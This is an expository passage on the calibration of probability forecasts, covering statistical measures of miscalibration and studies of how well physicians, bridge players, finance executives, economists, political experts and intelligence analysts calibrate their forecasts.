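These counts are for forecasts at a single probability, so someone who uses the whole scale needs several times as many in all. Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to check. After 100 independent forecasts of 1%, a calibrated forecaster has a 37% chance of having seen no events. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 2% would still see none 13% of the time.

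Forecasts on related questions give less information because the same luck can affect several outcomes. If any two outcomes in a group of m questions have a correlation of ρ, the number of forecasts needed for the same precision rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is three, so 50 forecasts give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The standard error of the observed frequency for 90% forecasts rises from 0.042 to 0.073. In the extreme case, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 90% to 50 statements that will all be true or all be false depending on one election. She has a 90% chance of getting all 50 right and a 10% chance of getting all 50 wrong.

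The weather on one day is related to the weather on the next, but Dawid's theorem still holds because his forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast and takes it into account. Someone who answers 50 questions at one sitting, or has 50 forecasts open at once, can't do that. Seidenfeld argued that calibration curves from surveys are useless for correcting people's probabilities unless researchers consider how the questions are connected. Researchers can at least count the separate elections, wars or markets the questions depend on, and calculate the margin of error from groups of related questions instead of single questions.

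### Why perfect forecasters seem to make errors

Expected calibration error is above zero on average even for a calibrated forecaster, if her record is limited. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to each of 50 independent events, and each does have an even chance of happening. She will probably not see exactly 25 of them happen. If 28 happen, the gap between her stated probability and the observed frequency is 0.06. The gap is also 0.06 if 22 happen, because the measure ignores direction. Gaps in opposite directions therefore don't cancel out in the average, and her expected gap is about 0.056.

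Using more categories increases the error that a calibrated forecaster should expect by chance. With 500 forecasts spread evenly over ten categories, the expected error is about 0.045. With the same forecasts divided into 20 categories, it is about 0.06. Very wide categories can hide real errors by letting them cancel out. Two forecasters' figures are therefore hard to compare unless the forecasters used similar probabilities on a similar number of questions and the researcher grouped their answers in the same way.

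The invented record of 200 forecasts used earlier to explain the calibration curve had an expected calibration error of 0.05. A perfectly calibrated person who made the same forecasts about independent events would have an average error of about 0.037, so luck could account for most of the 0.05.

Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding "consistency bars" to the curve to show how much a calibrated forecaster's hit rates can vary by chance. A computer simulates the outcomes many times, treating the stated probabilities as correct, and calculates the hit rate in each category each time. The researcher then draws a vertical bar covering, say, the middle 90% of the results. For 50 forecasts at 90%, the bar runs from about 82% to 96%, so a hit rate of 80% falls just outside it. A calibrated forecaster with ten categories should still expect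 about one point outside its bar. The bars are too short if the questions are related but the computer draws their outcomes independently.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable Reliability Diagrams for Probabilistic Classifiers*, removed the need to choose categories. Their method fits a curve to the outcomes, requiring only that the hit rate never falls as the stated probability rises. For example, five forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. The drop from 1 to 0 between the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5 breaks the requirement, so the method merges these two and gives both a hit rate of 0.5. The fitted values are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

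The difference between the Brier scores of the original forecasts and the fitted values measures miscalibration. Here the scores are 0.15 and 0.10, so the measured miscalibration is 0.05, though five forecasts could hardly show a real fault. The method stops researchers from choosing categories that flatter a forecaster, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck. It also can't show that a forecaster's probabilities are the wrong way round, because her fitted curve would be a flat line at the base rate.

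Since 2024, computer scientists have returned to Seidenfeld's objection and looked for calibration measures that do not reward false reports. Haghtalab, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, showed that under existing measures a forecaster can sometimes do far better by misreporting. They designed a measure under which an honest forecaster's expected penalty is never more than a fixed multiple of the lowest possible. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, designed one under which honesty achieves the lowest possible expected penalty, provided all forecasts are made before any outcome is known.

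Their solution works because the variances of independent events add up. For each category, it squares the difference between the number of events that happened and the number the forecasts implied, then adds the squares without dividing by the size of the category. If the forecaster with 50 days at 30% and 50 at 70% is honest, her expected penalty is 10.5 from each group, or 21 in total. If she says 50% every day, her expected penalty is also 21, so she no longer gains by hiding what she knows. If she says 40% and 60% instead, each group is off by five days on average, which adds 25 twice and brings the expected total to 71. Hartline and his colleagues use two categories, divided at a threshold, and average the results over all possible thresholds so that nobody has to choose one. A forecaster who says 50% every day gets the same mark as one who says 30% and 70%, so their measure can't replace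 a test of how well forecasters tell one day from another.

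## Doctors, bridge players, finance chiefs and economists, 1981 to 2024

Students in the laboratory were mostly overconfident, while weather forecasters gave thousands of well-calibrated probabilities in their work. The forecasters' greater knowledge of their subject does not seem to fully explain the difference. In the laboratory, psychology students were no better calibrated on psychology than on general topics. When later researchers tested physicians, bridge players, finance chiefs and economists on uncertainties from their own fields, only the expert bridge players were well calibrated.

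### Physicians and a rare disease

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians' probabilities of pneumonia were too high when compared with chest X-ray results. The estimates still contained useful information, because they reflected how much more some symptoms reveal than others, both when a symptom was present and when it was absent.

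Most people with a cough do not have pneumonia, and the chance of something rare is easy to overestimate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have pneumonia, and that a physician hears crackling in the chests of 80% of those 50 and 10% of the rest. She will hear it in 40 patients with pneumonia and 95 without, so a patient with crackling has a 30% chance of having the disease. On a hospital ward where half of the patients have pneumonia, that chance would be 89%. A physician who learned on the ward what crackling means, and used that figure at the clinic, would overestimate the chance of pneumonia by almost 60 percentage points.

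Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead doubted that their physicians were making it, because the physicians appeared to use base rates correctly. But a low base rate can lead to overestimates even if a physician knows it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a 2% chance of pneumonia and the other 100 have a 60% chance. A physician knows both figures but puts a tenth of the patients in each group into the wrong group. She then says 60% for 90 high-risk patients and 90 low-risk patients. About 56 of these 180 patients, or 31%, have pneumonia. Her average estimate for all 1,000 patients is 12%, although only about 8% have the disease.

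If the two groups had been the same size, the same rate of mistakes would have lowered her hit rate only from 60% to 54%. Physicians who sort patients equally well can therefore have very different calibration curves in different clinics. She could correct her error by saying 31% instead of 60%, but only in a clinic with as little pneumonia as hers.

Physicians may also give too little weight to normal findings. In the first example, a patient without the crackling sound has only about a 1% chance of pneumonia, but a physician who ignores this normal finding will leave her estimate at 5%. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* that physicians misused normal findings when managing patients with acute coughs. They suggested that people find it hard to think about absent problems and that patients dwell on what is wrong. This is compatible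 with the earlier result, since physicians could know which normal findings matter most and still underrate all of them.

The other common explanation is that physicians exaggerate because missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. This is a good reason to order the X-ray, but not to raise the probability. If an X-ray brings a benefit of B to a patient who has pneumonia and costs C for one who does not, it is worth ordering when the probability is above

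C/(B + C)

If the benefit is 19 times the cost, the threshold for ordering an X-ray is 5%. A physician who thinks the chance is 10% should already order one, and doesn't need to say 60% to justify it.

Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that most physicians appeared to use thresholds, acting as though a patient had pneumonia only above a certain probability. This suggests that they took the consequences of a mistake into account. But the thresholds differed a lot between physicians, which makes the result hard to interpret. A physician who doubles every probability out of caution and acts when the doubled figure reaches 10% makes the same decisions as one who states her real beliefs and acts at 5%. Researchers who see only the stated probabilities and the decisions can't tell whether two physicians with different thresholds differ in how much they fear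 a missed case or in how much they exaggerate.

The X-rays could also account for part of the error. An X-ray can miss pneumonia, especially early on, and a physician who was right about such a patient would count as wrong.

Clinical researchers have since shown a similar pattern with events that are not all rare. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares the forecasts of people who led clinical trials with what happened in those trials:

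| Event | Average forecast | Happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Recruited enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on the main result and much worse on the other two. They still had some idea of which trials would succeed. In a random pair of one trial that achieved its main result and one that did not, the successful trial would have had the higher forecast about 77% of the time.

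The investigators overestimated the rarest event most, as one would expect if low base rates were responsible. But the first two events happened almost equally often, and the investigators overestimated one by 16 points and the other by 36. Something besides the base rate must explain that difference. Investigators have to promise funders that they will recruit enough patients, which may make it harder for them to admit, even to themselves, that they probably won't. Because the investigators were forecasting their own projects, the results are only indirect evidence about how physicians diagnose strangers.

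### Bridge players

Gideon Keren's *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987) is the best evidence that experts outside meteorology can be well calibrated. In the card game bridge, two pairs of players compete for 13 tricks. Before play, the pairs bid by promising to win a certain number of tricks, and the highest bid becomes the contract. Keren asked expert and amateur players for the probability that a contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

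Bridge players need such probabilities in order to bid well. Suppose a pair can stop at a promise of nine tricks, with hearts as trumps, or go on to promise ten. In the most common scoring system, the results are:

| | Takes ten tricks | Takes nine tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Promises ten | 420 points | −50 points |
| Promises nine | 170 points | 140 points |

Promising the tenth trick gains 250 points if the pair takes it and loses 190 if the pair does not, so it is worth doing if the chance of taking ten tricks is above 190/440, or 43%. The figure is 35% when the pair is "vulnerable", which raises both bonuses and penalties. A player faces many such decisions in an evening, sees the result of each within minutes, and loses points if she is too optimistic.

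Amateurs play under the same rules and see their results just as fast, so quick feedback and scoring that penalises overconfidence are not enough to make someone calibrated. Experts have usually played many more hands, and they may also study their mistakes more carefully. Or the game may select for good judgement rather than teach it, since players who estimate their chances badly lose more often and are less likely to become experts.

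The bridge players also affect the outcome they predict. An amateur who says 80% may judge the cards correctly but misjudge how well she will play them. A physician's estimate, by contrast, does not change whether the patient has pneumonia today.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used a much larger set of forecasts. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University sent a survey to 2,000 to 3,000 US financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. The executives gave their expected return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They also gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would exceed it. The actual return should fall between these two figures 80% of the time.

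Over 13,346 forecasts, it did so 36% of the time:

| | Below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All 40 surveys | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm markets, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Surveys when markets expected less volatility | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Surveys when markets expected more volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

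The market did better than the executives' ranges about as often as it did worse, so they were not simply too optimistic. Two stock-market crashes in ten years can't explain the result either, because the ranges were too narrow even in the calmest period. When markets were uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not nearly enough.

These forecasts were far from independent, because everyone who answered the same survey was predicting the same number and each one-year forecast overlapped with the next three. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and estimated a standard error of 7.8 points, less than a fifth of the 44-point shortfall.

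Historical returns support the same conclusion without relying on one unusual decade. The executives' average range, from −2.7% to 11.8%, was 14.5 points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of yearly returns covered 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with the historical average and spread, the executives' average range would contain about a third of them. The executives' forecasts had no detectable relation to what the market did, so skill at predicting it doesn't appear to justify their narrower ranges.

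They did better when forecasting the average yearly return over the next ten years. Their ranges were 9.4 points wide on average, compared with a historical range of 12.4 points, but only 18% of them gave a range at least as wide as the historical one.

Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident people were more likely to answer the survey, which usually had a response rate of only 5% to 8%. The companies in their sample were larger than average, and executives at larger companies were slightly better calibrated, so a more representative sample might have been worse calibrated. Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki later studied Japanese chief executives and also found that about 36% of returns fell inside the 80% ranges.

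Ben-David and colleagues then considered whether the executives were overprecise because they were bad with numbers. In one survey they asked how many years it would take to turn one dollar into a million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives guessed between 19 and 21 without a calculator. Those who guessed badly were no more overprecise about the stock market than those who guessed well. Education did not help either, since executives with more education gave narrower ranges for ten-year returns, as did older executives.

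The executives also gave very narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, and those who were most certain about the stock market were the most certain about their projects. This suggests that the narrow market ranges were not only the result of executives taking a survey question lightly because nothing depended on their answer. The companies of the most certain executives also tended to invest and borrow more, but Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that the narrow ranges caused this.

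### Do people learn from a miss?

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed executives who answered the survey repeatedly, covering 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. When the market return fell outside an executive's range, the executive's next range was wider. The executives learned something from these misses, but their ranges were still far too narrow.

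An executive who expects to miss two years in ten learns little from one miss. Even if she actually misses closer to six in ten, she may need several years to be sure that her misses are not bad luck. The executives may also have widened their ranges because of market volatility rather than their misses. Returns fall outside a range most often when the market is volatile, and volatility is a good reason to be less certain about next year.

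### Economists

Many economists who forecast for a living take part in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. The survey has collected predictions about the American economy since 1968. For some questions, it divides the possible results into ranges, such as inflation below 0%, from 0% to 1% and from 1% to 2%, and each forecaster divides 100% probability among them. A forecaster who puts 53% on one range thinks the result is slightly more likely than not to fall there.

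Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, as The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports. When they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time. Students who said they were certain of quiz answers had been right about 80% of the time, though their questions had only two possible answers. The economists showed little sign of being too optimistic about the economy, according to *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*'s *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Like the executives, they had put too much probability on too narrow a range of outcomes.

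Random error in the reported probabilities could produce some of this gap, as it can in other calibration data, because the range a forecaster rates most likely is often one whose probability she has overstated by chance.

Noise does not easily explain why the error depends on how far ahead economists look. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined the same survey from 1982 to 2022. His results appeared on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, and in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). The forecasters' stated uncertainty roughly matched the size of their errors for the near future, but they were clearly overconfident when forecasting more than a year ahead. Campbell and Moore's overall figures therefore do not describe every forecast in the survey, and how far to trust an economist's forecast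 should depend on how far ahead it looks.

The economists may also trust themselves too much. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) separated the part of each change in a forecast that responded to public news from the rest. They traced the biases in the survey to forecasters putting too much faith in information that only they had. Like Tversky's participants after they had met a stranger, an economist with a private hunch about inflation has a strong impression that may have little predictive value.

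If private information is mostly noise, averaging many forecasts should remove most of that noise. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compares finance chiefs' forecasts of American economic growth with those of the professional forecasters. The finance chiefs disagreed with one another three times as much, but their consensus was as accurate as the professionals'. However, a group whose average forecast is accurate can still consist of people who are each much too certain.

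### Working conditions compared

The four studies tempt one to conclude that people become calibrated when they make the same kind of judgement often and quickly learn whether they were right. The table compares the conditions under which each group usually works:

| | Physicians | Expert bridge players | Finance chiefs | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the outcome | Sometimes, if they order a test or the patient returns | Within minutes | After a year | After months or years |
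| Repetition | Many patients | Many hands in an evening | Up to four surveys a year | Four surveys a year |
| Cost of a bad probability | Missed cases cost more than false alarms | Lost points | None from the survey | Little from the survey |
| How often the event happens | Rarely | Often | 80% if calibrated | Varies with the range |
| Result | Probabilities too high | Almost perfect calibration | 36% inside 80% ranges | 53% confident, 23% right |

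Weather forecasters match the bridge experts in most of these rows. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, citing other research, similarly attributes differences in overconfidence partly to the frequency and type of feedback people receive, and lists experience and incentives as highly likely factors too.

Bridge experts have fast feedback, constant practice, a score that rewards good estimates, and events that are not rare. Finance chiefs have none of the first three when they predict the stock market. Any or all of these differences might explain the results, but the comparison can't establish which, because no study changed one condition while keeping the others the same.

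The questions also differed. Physicians and bridge players gave the probability of an event, finance chiefs gave the ends of a range, and economists divided probability among several ranges. Laboratory participants often made much larger errors when asked for ranges, even with the same feedback and incentives. Keren's experts might have done worse if he had asked them for an 80% range for the number of tricks, and Ben-David and colleagues might have found a smaller error if they had asked executives for the probability that the market would rise.

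Some comparisons within a profession are fairer tests of whether feedback improves calibration. Amateur bridge players got the same feedback as the experts but were less well calibrated, so feedback alone can't be sufficient. The same economists, working for the same employers, forecast both the next few months and the next few years, and they answer questions in the same form. Their better record at short range fits the idea that quick feedback helps. But short-range forecasts are also easier, because much of the year's data may already be available. Laboratory participants looked less overconfident on easy questions even without being told the answers.

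The feedback explanation doesn't fit physicians as well as it seems to. They are more likely to order an X-ray when they think pneumonia is likely, so they should often discover that a high estimate was wrong. But they may see a clear X-ray as good news about the patient rather than as a mistake in their estimate. Without a tally, a physician can't know that more than 40% of the patients given a 60% chance of pneumonia turn out to have clear X-rays.

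An experiment could test that explanation by giving some physicians in a clinic a regular count of their estimates and results, and giving others only the X-rays. Both groups would see the same kinds of patients and have the same reasons to fear missing a case. If only the first group improved, the lack of a count would be a likely cause of the original error. If neither group improved, the physicians' attitude to missed cases would be a more likely cause.

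The evidence is clearer that expertise in a subject is not enough to make someone well calibrated. Finance chiefs and economists know far more about markets and the economy than most people do, but both groups were badly overconfident. Nobody could have learned this from their qualifications. Finance chiefs with more education tended to give narrower long-run ranges, even though the long-run ranges needed to be wider.

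## Political experts and intelligence analysts, 1984 to 2025

Political experts learn even less from their mistakes than finance chiefs, who can compare the range they predicted for the stock market with the actual result a year later. A commentator who writes that a government "may well fall" gives neither a probability nor a deadline, so nobody can show that she was wrong. Anyone who wants to test political experts first has to get them to state both.

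### Forecasts with three outcomes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts between 1984 and 2003 and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including academics, journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that they had more than 12 years of experience on average. They gave him 82,361 probabilities on questions inside and outside their own fields, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada and whether apartheid would end peacefully.

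A typical question had three possible outcomes. Things could stay roughly the same or change in either direction. For example, a country's economic growth could stay within its recent range, speed up or slow down. The expert gave each outcome a probability, and the three probabilities added up to 100%.

In this format, a forecaster who knows nothing can give each outcome a probability of one third. Like the forecaster who always says 50%, this one is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.222. Tetlock compared this kind of guessing to a chimpanzee throwing darts.

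An expert can know more than the chimp and still score worse if she is overconfident. Suppose she always gives 60% to the outcome she favours and 20% to each of the other two, and her favourite happens 45% of the time. That is much better than a random pick, but her Brier score is 0.227, which is worse than the chimp's. If she had given 45% to her favourite and 27.5% to each of the others, she would have scored 0.215 and beaten the chimp.

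Tetlock's political experts were also seriously overconfident, which he called the book's major finding in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. They did better than undergraduates but worse than simple rules. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins notes that they lost even to a rule that the recent past would continue. They lost by a much wider margin to statistical models that predicted each quantity from past data.

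Another review, LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that the experts barely outperformed chimps. Tetlock thinks many readers judged the experts too harshly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that Tetlock's book showed that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and struggled to beat base rates when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They deny that it showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps.

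The choice of questions matters here, as it did in the dispute over laboratory quizzes. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins discusses, argued that Tetlock had asked only questions that were hard for experts. A professor of Russian politics and a well-read chemist may predict the Kremlin's future equally well even if the professor knows more about Russian politics. Easier questions might have shown a large difference between experts and the general public, whom Tetlock did not test.

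### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that experts' forecasting skill had little to do with their experience or field and more to do with how they thought. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, he borrows two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, while foxes "know many little things" and are comfortable with ambiguity and contradiction. For example, a hedgehog might explain every crisis by the failure of central planning, while a fox would look at the budget, the army and the president's age.

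Foxes had both better calibration and better resolution than hedgehogs, so this was not merely the result of caution. Hedgehogs were too ready to predict change, according to LeCompte. One big theory could have this effect because it gives a reason for change but not the many dull reasons things usually stay the same. Tetlock also noticed that the media prize hedgehogs' tenacity in argument, so the experts the public hears most may be among the worst forecasters.

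Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock had asked some experts in advance how likely various events would be if their own view was right and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then calculate from the laws of probability how far each event should change their minds. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes who were surprised moved about 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the opposite direction.

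For example, an expert might be 80% sure of her theory and say that a certain event would be four times as likely if the theory were wrong. If the event happens, her odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%. A typical fox would drop to about 62%, and a typical hedgehog only to 74%.

### Excuses and adjusted scores

Tetlock studied how experts reacted when their forecasts failed. Few concluded that their theories were wrong. In his opening chapter, he gives the example of supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who had predicted that the army would find weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up. Others admitted the error but said it was the right mistake to make, because underestimating Saddam Hussein would have been more dangerous.

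Experts also often defended failed forecasts by saying that they had almost been right. Quebec, for example, voted against independence in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had predicted secession could fairly say that it almost happened. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts readily accepted such arguments when they protected a failed forecast, but were less willing to accept them when they threatened the experts' view of the past. Those who liked closure and simplicity were especially likely to use near misses to defend a failed forecast.

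The excuses are sometimes reasonable, and Tetlock tried to adjust the scores for them. A researcher can count a secession that nearly happened as, for example, 0.3 of an event instead of 0. An expert who had given it 80% would then have a squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.64, but the error of someone who had said 10% would rise from 0.01 to 0.04. The adjustment is fair only if it applies to everyone, including people whose forecasts were right but nearly proved wrong.

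Forecasts that get the timing wrong are harder to judge. Suppose an expert predicts that a regime will fall within five years, and it falls in the seventh. Extending deadlines to credit such forecasts changes the question, even though it seems petty to call her simply wrong. An event with a 5% chance each year has a 23% chance of happening within five years and a 40% chance within ten, so an expert who meant ten years should have given a different probability.

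Experts also complained that some had faced harder questions than others. A researcher can adjust for this by comparing each expert with the base rate for the same questions, as in the example of the two doctors whose patients had different rates of disease.

The last excuse is that experts exaggerate dangers on purpose. A researcher can allow for this by counting the squared error w times as heavily when the danger is real. An expert who believes the chance is q then gets the best expected score by stating

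p = wq/(wq + 1 − q)

If w is 4 and she believes the chance of war is 20%, she should say 50%. Scoring her this way doesn't penalize the exaggeration, but a minister who hears "50%" still can't tell whether she believes 50% or 20%. The excuse also applies only to dangers, so it can't explain why someone overestimated the chance of an economic boom.

In the book, these adjustments narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, but only assumptions very generous to the hedgehogs closed it. This is good evidence that the hedgehogs' poor scores were not just the result of harsh marking.

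Adjustments can matter more when a few dramatic events decide the result. Tetlock also asked for forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 he asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. When the last period ended in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers scored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and disappeared when they scored them as if there had been a nuclear war. The samples were small and the forecasters had been rushed, so even the main result is uncertain.

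### What "likely" means

Tetlock could score his experts because they gave him numerical probabilities, but governments mostly receive forecasts in words. *Value of Precision* (Friedman and colleagues, 2017) describes an example from 1961, when American military planners gave a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote their report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

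Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates, had met the same problem ten years earlier. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixed meanings in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" 75%, give or take about 12. Many analysts, whom Kent called poets, disliked the idea.

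American intelligence agencies later adopted a standard of this kind. Under the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

A researcher scoring the word "likely" has to fix its numerical meaning before seeing the outcomes. Suppose 65% of the events that analysts call "likely" happen. The analysts are calibrated if "likely" means anything from 55% to 80%, overconfident by ten points if it means 75%, and underconfident by five if it means 60%. A researcher who chooses the meaning afterwards can reach any of these verdicts. Meanings also differ between countries. "Almost certain" stands for 90% in the Canadian forecasts described below but for a higher probability in the United States, where a hit rate of 90% would therefore indicate overconfidence.

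Resolution doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how often the events in each category happen. If 85% of the events called "very likely" happen and 60% of those called "likely" do, the words are informative whatever numbers anyone attaches to them.

The event needs a clear definition too. "Relations will probably deteriorate" can't be scored until someone has said what counts as deterioration, by when, and who will judge it, preferably someone other than the forecaster. The researcher also needs a rule for conditional forecasts, such as "if the talks fail, fighting is likely", which can't be scored if the condition is never met. A forecast that appears in both the summary and the body of a report should count only once.

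### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes dealt with all of these problems using real intelligence reports. Their 2014 study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, covers the Middle East and Africa division of the unit that writes strategic assessments for Canada's government. In internal drafts, the division's 15 analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, chosen from nine values ranging from 0/10 to 10/10, but they left these numbers out of the finished reports.

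Between March 2005 and December 2011, the division's reports contained 3,881 separate judgements. Mandel and Barnes narrowed them down as follows:

| Stage | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on a condition | 2,315 |
| With a number attached | 1,943 |
| With a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Made by one analyst, with complete records | 1,514 |

Most of the forecasts without numbers used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too vague to translate. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

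The analysts did very well, with 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for base-rate uncertainty, plus 0.016 for calibration, minus 0.182 for resolution). Their resolution was 76% of the maximum possible, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Leaving out the vague forecasts made little difference. When Mandel and Barnes included them, counting each as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097.

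The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which averaged 7.6 percentage points. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard forecasts than on easy ones, the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect, and more underconfident on subjects that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspected a professional habit of caution, although the analysts rarely hedged with forecasts between 40% and 60%.

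Someone who knows that forecasts are too timid can correct them. Mandel and Barnes turned each probability f into

t = fᵃ/(fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

which amounts to raising the odds to the power a. The value that fitted best was 2.2. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. The typical gap between probability and hit rate, measured as the square root of the calibration term, fell from 12.7 points to 4.2.

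Since analysts would not want to write 92% on a nine-point scale, Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each corrected forecast to the nearest value on the scale. Together, the correction and rounding turned 60% into 75%, 75% into 90%, and 90% into 100%. The gap was still only 4.6 points. But the rounding erases the difference between a forecast of 90% and a claim of certainty, which might matter to a general.

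Mandel and Barnes fitted the correction to the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so it would probably work somewhat less well on new ones. They pointed out that officials who have read an agency's reports for years may already take "likely" to mean "very likely". If the agency corrects its forecasts without telling those officials, they will correct them again.

It is less clear how hard the forecasts were. The base-rate uncertainty of 0.240 means that about 40% or 60% of the forecast events happened, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were difficult, because analysts also forecast that things would not happen. Suppose half of their forecasts say that one country will not invade another this year, and the other half put the chance of an invasion at 5%. If there are no invasions, half of the statements come true, even though all of the forecasts were easy. Comparing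 the analysts with someone who always predicts no change would have shown how much the analysts added. Mandel and Barnes did not make such a comparison, though Tetlock did.

In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and scored them. These forecasts were also well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. The reports' most prominent judgements were as accurate as the rest, which Mandel and Barnes took as evidence that the analysts had not mostly picked easy topics.

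### Nearly two thousand security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found almost the opposite. From 2015 to 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries at four colleges for senior military and security staff, run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. About three-quarters were serving in the armed forces, and the rest were civilians such as diplomats and intelligence officers. In most groups, more than 90% of those invited took part, so the results don't come only from people who were eager to participate.

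Each official gave a probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced about 63,000 answers in total. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were severely overconfident:

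| Probability given | Statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When the officials said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but as with the invented expert above, their overconfidence cancelled out what they knew. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online did about as badly. Friedman has found similar biases in students and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

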